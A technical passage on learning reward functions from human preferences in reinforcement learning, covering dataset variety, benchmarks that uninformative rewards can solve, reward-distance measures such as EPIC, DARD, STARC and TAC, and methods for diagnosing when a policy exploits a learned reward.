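$$z_\parallel = \frac{z^\top u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel .$$

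It then fits the preference using only the reward from $z_\parallel$. In the version shown in the table, it also pushes the rewards from $z_\perp$ to be equal for the two trajectories. For example, let $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(1,1)$, and let the preferred trajectory be $(3,5)$ and the other $(1,2)$. The rewards from $z_\parallel$ are 3 and 1, and only these are used to fit the preference. The rewards from $z_\perp$ are 5 and 2, and training pushes them closer together.

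Even with reasons, the method needs varied data, and its success here depends on having several tasks. A network trained only on the picking task could encode redness along the vector for "the cube is larger" and fit every comparison. The reason adds information because the same vector must also account for preferences in tasks where the larger cube is blue. This ties the preferences to a common cause and keeps the network from learning a separate colour rule for each task. In the background-colour experiment, a looser version of the method reached 79% and 90%.

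The method still helps when only some comparisons come with reasons. On picking with numerical inputs and two tasks, accuracy after the colour swap was 82% with a reason for every pair, 78% with a reason for one pair in four, and 60% with the ordinary loss. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, accuracy rose to 91%. On pulling with numerical inputs and four tasks, however, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training (86% against 91%).

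A script wrote all of these reasons, so they were always relevant and never mistaken. People give vague or incomplete reasons, and sometimes don't know why they prefer something. Still, a labeller who has just watched two clips could add a few words with little extra effort, and even occasional reasons might reveal a difference between the clips that the dataset's builder had overlooked.

### Benchmarks that a wrong reward can solve

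Studies of dataset composition often train the final policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data and can produce good policies even from bad rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on 17 standard datasets by replacing every true reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. These are some of the resulting scores.

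| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Half Cheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Half Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Motorway merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
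| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On Hopper's medium-replay data, a policy trained with a constant reward outperformed one trained with the true reward. Such a dataset can't show whether varied trajectories improve a learned reward, because even an uninformative reward does as well as the true one. Shin and colleagues kept only five datasets, on which policies trained with uninformative rewards missed at least 20% of the achievable gain. The two mazes and the motorway task pass this threshold easily, while Half Cheetah's random data barely reaches it. The fifth, a kitchen task, has scores of 0.2 to 0.3, which are too close together to give much confidence in it as a test.

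The algorithm may account for part of the problem. Even with the true reward, it scored 468 on expert Half Cheetah data, compared with 4,096 on mediocre data. It clearly made poor use of the expert data, so the choice of reward can't have mattered much there.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with five algorithms in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training about 16,000 agents in total. They tested rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On some datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than the policy that collected the data, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward.

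Their explanation has two parts. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic, so they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data doesn't show. The trained policy therefore tries to stay in recorded situations as long as possible, which is the "survival instinct" of the title. Second, many datasets have a bias that makes this a good strategy. When Hopper falls over, the episode ends and the recording stops, so the long recordings are the ones in which it stayed up. A policy that avoids reaching the end of a recording will avoid falling, whatever reward it receives.

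Half Cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so they lack this length bias. In Half Cheetah, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data, though copying good data still earns a high score.

Li and colleagues measure the bias by training policies on zero, random and negated rewards. They divide an estimate of the best possible return by the difference between that estimate and the worst policy's return. If the best return is 100 and the three policies earn 90, 85 and 80, the bias is $100/(100-80)=5$. If the worst policy earns 20 instead, the bias is 1.25, and the reward has much more influence on the result.

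When a narrow dataset is compared with a varied one, and each supplies both the comparisons for learning the reward and the recordings for training the policy, the narrow dataset may produce the better policy because its recordings are safer to copy, even if its learned reward is worse. A fairer design fits one reward to each dataset, then trains policies with each reward on the same third collection of recordings or in a simulator.

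### What varied recordings made possible

On the small maze, Shin and colleagues used a long recording of a ball rolling between random points, and 15 comparisons gave a reward that worked almost as well as the true one. On the medium maze, 15 were not enough. For Half Cheetah, they started with 50 comparisons and added 10 per round, because its state has 17 numbers instead of the maze's 4.

They also report that choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks beat random choice on all five selected datasets. Their table contradicts this, since random pairs scored 110 on motorway merging and disagreement scored 89. Each score is an average of three runs. On the medium maze, the advantage of disagreement shrinks from 15 points to 1 if the average gives less weight to extreme runs.

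In some tests, the learned reward produced behaviour that the recordings never showed in full. One of the researchers labelled comparisons between recordings of the same kind of point-to-point movement in an open maze, and the ball learned to circle the maze anticlockwise. Another test used 1,000 random attempts at moving a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 under the learned policy. When the comparisons favoured spinning the pole anticlockwise, the number of steps spent doing so rose from 72 to 190.

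The data had to contain the pieces of good behaviour and enough contrast to show which pieces were better, but no single recording had to be good as a whole. This supports collecting a wide range of states, at least in problems with few dimensions, where random movement reaches most of the states that matter. Random torques on a robot with dozens of joints would almost never produce a piece of a good stride.

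### When variety costs more than it gives

Offline training depends more on a good reward when the dataset is varied. The medium-replay recordings for Hopper and Walker come from many different policies, so a learned policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did worse than the true reward on these datasets, and they warn that varied data can hurt if the reward is poor. For someone training offline with only a few unreliable labels, a narrow set of competent recordings may be safer, though it would make it harder to learn behavior better than what was recorded.

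Variety can also use up the labelling budget on pairs that teach the network little. If the current network gives an answer a 99% probability, and that probability is accurate, the label provides 0.08 bits of information on average, so a dozen such labels provide less information than one that the network can't predict. Mixing in many random trajectories produces a lot of these pairs. However, a pair that is easy for a person isn't necessarily easy for the network. Tien and colleagues' reward for Reacher, for example, would have ranked a spinning arm above one touching its target, which anyone can see is wrong. It therefore makes more sense to drop pairs that the network already orders confidently and correctly than pairs that look obvious to a person, while keeping a few of the pairs the network finds easy as a check.

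Irrelevant trajectories also waste labels. If half the recordings show states that no sensible policy would visit, only a quarter of random pairs compare two relevant trajectories, so 300 labels include about 75 such comparisons. A few bad trajectories at the bottom of the ranking can prevent a whole class of exploits, but after hundreds of recordings of a robot twitching on the floor, another one is unlikely to prevent any more.

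Differences in raters' standards cause more problems as the data becomes more varied. Suppose one person weights distance and time upright in the ratio 2 to 1, and another in the ratio 1 to 2. They agree about any two runs in which both features improve together, so their difference doesn't show up in a narrow dataset made of such pairs. If the feature differences between runs point in random directions, they disagree on about 20% of pairs. A reward fitted to their pooled labels is then a compromise that may suit neither of them, and filtering out "wrong" labels would discard one person's preferences. It's safer to record who gave each label and have everyone judge some of the same pairs before combining the labels.

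Pooling people's answers is useful when they share a goal. In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each answered 100 comparisons to teach the same goal location in the medium maze. A reward trained on all their answers did better than most of the rewards trained on one person's answers. The study doesn't test what happens when people want different things.

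## Testing the learned reward

In Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiments, the learned reward ordered 97% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it rarely succeeded, so one good score isn't enough to trust a reward. Policy training takes the most compute of any test, so it makes sense to start with the tests that need only existing labels and train a policy later, only if the reward passes the earlier tests.

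### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The easiest test to run is to measure the share of held-out pairs that the reward orders correctly. Splitting this share by trajectory source makes it much more useful. As an invented example, suppose someone holds out 60 trajectories, 20 each from checkpoints, a noisy clone and reward-free exploration, and gets these results.

| Pairs | Number | Ordered correctly |
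|---|---|---|
| Both from checkpoints | 190 | 95% |
| Both from the clone | 190 | 97% |
| Both from exploration | 190 | 60% |
| Checkpoint against clone | 400 | 96% |
| Checkpoint against exploration | 400 | 97% |
| Clone against exploration | 400 | 88% |

Overall accuracy is 91%, but the reward is little better than guessing when it ranks one strange movement against another. A new policy may produce many such movements early in training. A harder version of the test leaves one source of trajectories out of training and measures accuracy on that source, which gives some idea of how the reward will handle behaviour that is missing from its training data.

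The pairs should also be split by quality gap, for example by how many places apart the two trajectories are in the ranking. Mistakes on close pairs are normal, but even a few on distant pairs suggest that the reward depends on the wrong feature.

Wrong labels limit the score any reward can reach. If each label is wrong with probability $q$, a reward with a true accuracy of $a$ agrees with a share $m = a(1-q)+(1-a)q$ of the labels. With 15% of labels wrong, a perfect reward would agree with only 85% of them, and 80% agreement would mean a true accuracy of about 93%. The formula assumes that the labeller and the reward make mistakes independently. If they tend to misjudge the same pairs, the true accuracy is lower than the formula gives.

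Accuracy is more useful for rejecting bad rewards than for choosing among good ones. On two aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that decision trees matched the direction of the recorded preferences more often than neural networks but led to worse policies. These were training preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about accuracy on held-out pairs.

### The extrapolation plot

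An extrapolation plot shows learned return against true return for each trajectory, including trajectories better than any in the training data. These better trajectories matter most, because a new policy is supposed to perform in their range or above it.

The correlation over the whole plot can be high even when the learned reward ranks the best trajectories in the wrong order. In this invented example, the training data covers true returns from 1 to 6.

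| True return | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned return | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The correlation is 0.88, but among the four best trajectories it is −1, so optimising this reward would lead away from the best behaviour. Adding ten more poor trajectories, all in the right order, would raise the overall correlation to 0.985 without changing the order of the best four. SSRR's correlations of about 0.95 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the learned reward ordered the best trajectories. It's better to report a separate correlation for trajectories above the training range.

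In a benchmark, a policy trained on the true reward can supply the better trajectories. Without a true reward, one can fit a trial reward to the worst 70% of trajectories in a human ranking and test it on the best 30%. This tests the method and the kind of data rather than the final reward, which should be fit to the whole ranking.

A learned reward can also correlate well with the true reward and still be wrong at single steps. For a task in which one jet chases another, Bewley and colleagues fitted a decision tree that divides situations into 17 regions and gives each a fixed reward. Its step rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true ones. One region contained only a single step, and its reward was too high because that step came from the eighth-best trajectory, even though the jet was far from its target at the time. The policy trained on this tree still did slightly better than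 one with direct access to the true reward, so the error apparently did no harm. It might harm a policy that could reach that region and stay in it.

### Distances that need no policy

When the true reward is known, one can compare it with the learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state.

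*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes these differences before comparing two rewards.

1. Choose a distribution of states and one of actions, usually from recorded data.
2. Replace each reward $R(s,a,s')$ by
$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$
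where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random draws from those distributions. If $R$ contains potential shaping, every term in $\Phi$ cancels.
3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
4. Report the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

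The result doesn't depend on scale, constant shifts or shaping, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) summarises, but it does depend on the transitions in step 3. The feeding robot, for example, learned to reduce the spoon's signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. If every recorded state is in front of the mouth, the EPIC distance is 0. If the states are spread evenly in front of and behind the mouth, the correlation is 0 and the EPIC distance is 0.71. Someone who computes EPIC on the narrow dataset that trained the reward will therefore miss the fault.

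Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a similar trap. In their maze task, a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. They computed EPIC distances using transitions from random actions, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return of trained policy |
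|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by AIRL, from states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences when tested on random or expert data alone. Mixing expert and random actions reveals the problem, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then make it stray from the goal. This is a good reason to test a reward on data from several sources, even if the training data came from only one.

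Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits how much true return is lost by optimising the wrong reward. With $D$ for the EPIC distance, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D .$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and neither reward's best policy may use any transition more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that either policy uses, no finite $K$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply. Even when it applies, the bound is loose. With $K=10$, a discount of 0.99 and true rewards of 1 or −1, the bound is at least 16,000 times the distance, while the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore uninformative for distances above 0.0125, and the reward learned from preferences had a distance of at least 0.057.

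### Impossible transitions and stronger guarantees

Step 2 of EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the learned reward on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data covers such a jump, so the learned reward for it is close to arbitrary. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next states from a model of the environment instead.

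The difference mattered in their version of the Reacher task. A reward fitted directly to numerical reward labels led to a return of 82.3, while one learned from preferences led to 32.8. Yet on transitions from random actions, EPIC put the preference-learned reward closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the fitted reward. DARD correctly put the preference-learned reward farther away, at 0.064 against 0.050, though such a small gap gives little indication of how much worse the policy would be.

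DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and it works poorly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem on a maze task that Gleave and colleagues had used. It is also likely in robotics, where time steps are short and rewards often change smoothly with distance to a goal.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with better guarantees. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$ and replaces the reward by

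$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, and $S'$ is the next state after action $a$. The result is how much better it is to take action $a$ first and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The method then rescales both adjusted rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are.

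A small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one can't do much harm under the other, and a large distance means that serious harm is possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither guarantee under their definition of harm, which compares all pairs of policies rather than just the optimal ones. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give the second guarantee in arbitrary environments. That is compatible with STARC's guarantee, because STARC is calculated for one particular environment. STARC's theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions, although one can also estimate the distance in continuous tasks.

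All three distances need a true reward or a good substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without one, researchers could look for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods or from different data. Agreement between rewards learned from the same dataset is weak evidence that they are correct, since they may share its spurious features. Disagreement is more informative, because if two networks fit the same labels but are far apart on a new policy's transitions, the dataset does not determine the reward there.

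### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A human ranking can take the place of the true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it contains the same information as accuracy.

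TAC also allows comparisons between gambles. Suppose a reward gives a safe drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward orders the other five pairs of these four options correctly, so its TAC is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. To match people's preference for staying parked, it would have to give a crash a return below −90. A ranking of the three certain outcomes could not reveal this error, because it shows only that a crash is worst, not how bad it is.

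The test result depends on which trajectories the person ranks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied trajectories, and took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Testing a reward for a robot with many joints would probably require more than 12.

In a test with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants chose the reward that led to the better policy 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see the TAC scores. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the same measure they used to judge the policies, which favours TAC.

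In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of tuning eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw TAC scores and 20% for the five who didn't. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The control group's average and standard error, both 0.20, imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Tuning was also slow, averaging 44 adjustments with TAC and 50 without.

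The same paper turns TAC into a training loss, called Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of correct pairs with a smooth function:

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\tanh\!\big(\alpha(\hat J(\tau_1)-\hat J(\tau_2))\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a gap. If a label contradicts a learned gap of 5, the Bradley–Terry loss has a gradient of 0.99. With $\alpha=1$, Soft-TAC's is about 0.0002, so a few wrong labels have little influence.

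On the landing task, Soft-TAC's policies succeeded 70% of the time and policies from the usual loss succeeded 50% of the time, but the difference wasn't significant. On Hopper, the two scored nearly the same, at 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 that the true reward produced. The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where Soft-TAC's policies averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the usual loss.

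Ignoring strongly contradicted labels could also do harm. When a network has learned a spurious feature, the few correct pairs that expose it look just like labelling mistakes, so Soft-TAC may ignore them too. Once TAC is the training objective, a high TAC on the training pairs is not an independent test.

### Training a policy and following both returns

The next test is to train a policy on the learned reward, save checkpoints, and measure each one's learned and true returns. These invented figures show a typical failure.

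| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned return | 5 | 40 | 62 | 80 | 95 |
| True return | 4 | 35 | 51 | 44 | 12 |

The two returns diverge after update 200. Only their directions can be compared, because the learned reward has an arbitrary scale. Rollouts from updates 200 and 300 should show the policy beginning to exploit the learned reward, which is easier to diagnose than the fully developed exploit at update 400.

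A poor policy can result from a poor reward or from reinforcement learning failing to optimise a good one. Scoring a known good trajectory with the learned reward helps tell these apart. If the trajectory scores higher than the new policy's rollouts, reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that the reward favours. If it scores lower, the reward wrongly favours the policy's worse behaviour.

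The policy used to test a learned reward should be trained from scratch. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies AIRL trained alongside its two learned rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as training on the true reward. New policies trained on the same learned rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the paths the original policies took, but not for the paths a new policy tried while learning.

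Changing the environment is another useful test. When the researchers moved the wall, the reward learned from preferences still produced a good policy, with a return of −5.0. Each test needs several training runs, with the average reported rather than the best, and a stay-alive reward as a baseline.

### Why a low average error is not enough

The D-REX theorem bounds the loss of return in terms of the learned reward's largest error in any state, which nobody can measure from a dataset. The average error on recorded steps is easier to estimate in a benchmark but gives a much weaker guarantee. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can only establish accuracy on its own distribution, and that optimising a reward changes the distribution.

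A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $\epsilon$ be the average size of the error, $|\hat r-r|$, over the steps in the dataset. Suppose that no step is more than $K$ times as common in a policy's discounted behaviour as in the dataset. The policy's learned and true returns then differ by at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If this holds for both the truly best policy $\pi^*$ and the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the learned reward, then

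$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2K\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose one recorded step in 10,000 shows a robot arm spinning. Spinning earns 0 under the true reward but 2 under the learned one. The two rewards agree everywhere else, where a step earns at most 1. The average error over the recorded steps is only 0.0002. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always spins has the highest learned return, 200, and a true return of 0, while the highest possible true return is 100.

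The inequality allows this because $K$ is 10,000 for the spinning policy and the bound is 400. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 would require an average error below 0.0000025. If the dataset contained no spinning at all, no error would be low enough.

A low enough error guarantees a good policy when the dataset includes every step a policy could take. How low depends on the rarest step a policy could exploit, so no single threshold works for every dataset. Adding a few hundred examples of rare behaviour can therefore help more than reducing the average error on common behaviour.

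### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside benchmarks, a person has to judge whether the new policy's rollouts are better than the recordings in the dataset. The learned reward will usually score the rollouts above everything in the dataset, because training maximised that score. The person should compare them with the best old recordings, without knowing which are new, since beating average recordings is too easy. If the new rollouts win 15 of 20 comparisons, their true win rate is probably between 53% and 89%.

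Watching a few rollouts is a poor way to find rare failures. One of Bewley and colleagues' aircraft policies broke the altitude limit in 8 of 500 flights. Someone watching 20 flights would have a 72% chance of seeing no violation. The researchers instead plotted altitude, distance and other features for all 500 flights, which makes rare violations easy to spot.

Probes test the reward itself by changing one feature and keeping the others fixed. For the invented Reacher reward with a small bonus for speed, one sweep over speed and another over distance would be enough to show that spinning gets more reward than reaching. A sweep should go beyond the range in the dataset, because a policy might leave that range, but it should use only physically possible states. Otherwise it tests the reward in situations that can't occur, as EPIC does when its samples include a robot teleporting.

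Some probes are unnecessary for a decision tree because its rules are readable. Bewley and colleagues could see that their tree for the chasing task had learned the altitude limit of 50. It had not learned the ideal following distance of 20, since the lowest distance in any rule was 43.3. They suggest that the dataset may have had too few comparisons to determine this distance, which indicates which recordings to add.

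### The second round of ranking

The new rollouts are also the best training data for correcting the reward. Suppose the old dataset has 100 ranked trajectories and a person picks 20 new ones from both before and after the policy went wrong. Binary insertion places each in the old ranking with at most 7 comparisons, or 140 in all. About 31% of all pairs then include at least one new trajectory, so the old data won't overwhelm the new. It's worth holding out a few more new rollouts to test the corrected reward.

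In this round, it's safer to train both the reward and the policy from scratch. Bewley and colleagues found that extending their existing tree after each batch of preferences left poor early choices in place, so they rebuilt it every time. A neural network could have a similar problem, which may partly explain why Tien and colleagues' repeated updates failed.

A reasonable time to stop adding rounds is when a person prefers the latest policy's rollouts to the best old recordings and the reward ranks those rollouts in roughly the same order as the person does.

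### Symptoms, gaps and repairs

These are likely explanations rather than certain ones, so it's worth checking a repair on a small scale before collecting a lot of data.

| Symptom | Likely gap in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is high overall but near chance within one source | Few comparisons of that kind of behaviour | Label more pairs within that source and between it and the others |
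| Accuracy is high on distant pairs but near chance on close ones | Few close comparisons, or unreliable labels for them | Compare whole trajectories, with several people judging each pair |
| Correlation is high overall but the best trajectories are in the wrong order | Too few good attempts | Add the best attempts available and rank them against each other |
| EPIC distance is small on the training data but large on mixed data | Whole regions that the dataset never visits | Add exploration, or let a good policy run and then disturb it |
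| Networks fitted to the same labels disagree about new rollouts | A trade-off between features that no comparison settles | Label the pairs on which they disagree most |
| Learned return rises while true return falls | No low-ranked examples of what the policy exploits | Rank rollouts from before and after the returns part |
| A good old recording has a higher learned return than the new policy | Possibly none, since policy training may have failed | Fix the training before collecting more data |
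| Reward keeps rising with an irrelevant feature | The feature rises with rank throughout the dataset | Add pairs that differ mainly in that feature |
| The policy takes risks that people would avoid | Rankings don't show how bad the worst outcomes are | Compare safe outcomes with gambles |
| The policy survives but makes no progress | Better recordings are also longer | Compare segments of equal length and, where idling is clearly bad, rank idle trajectories last |
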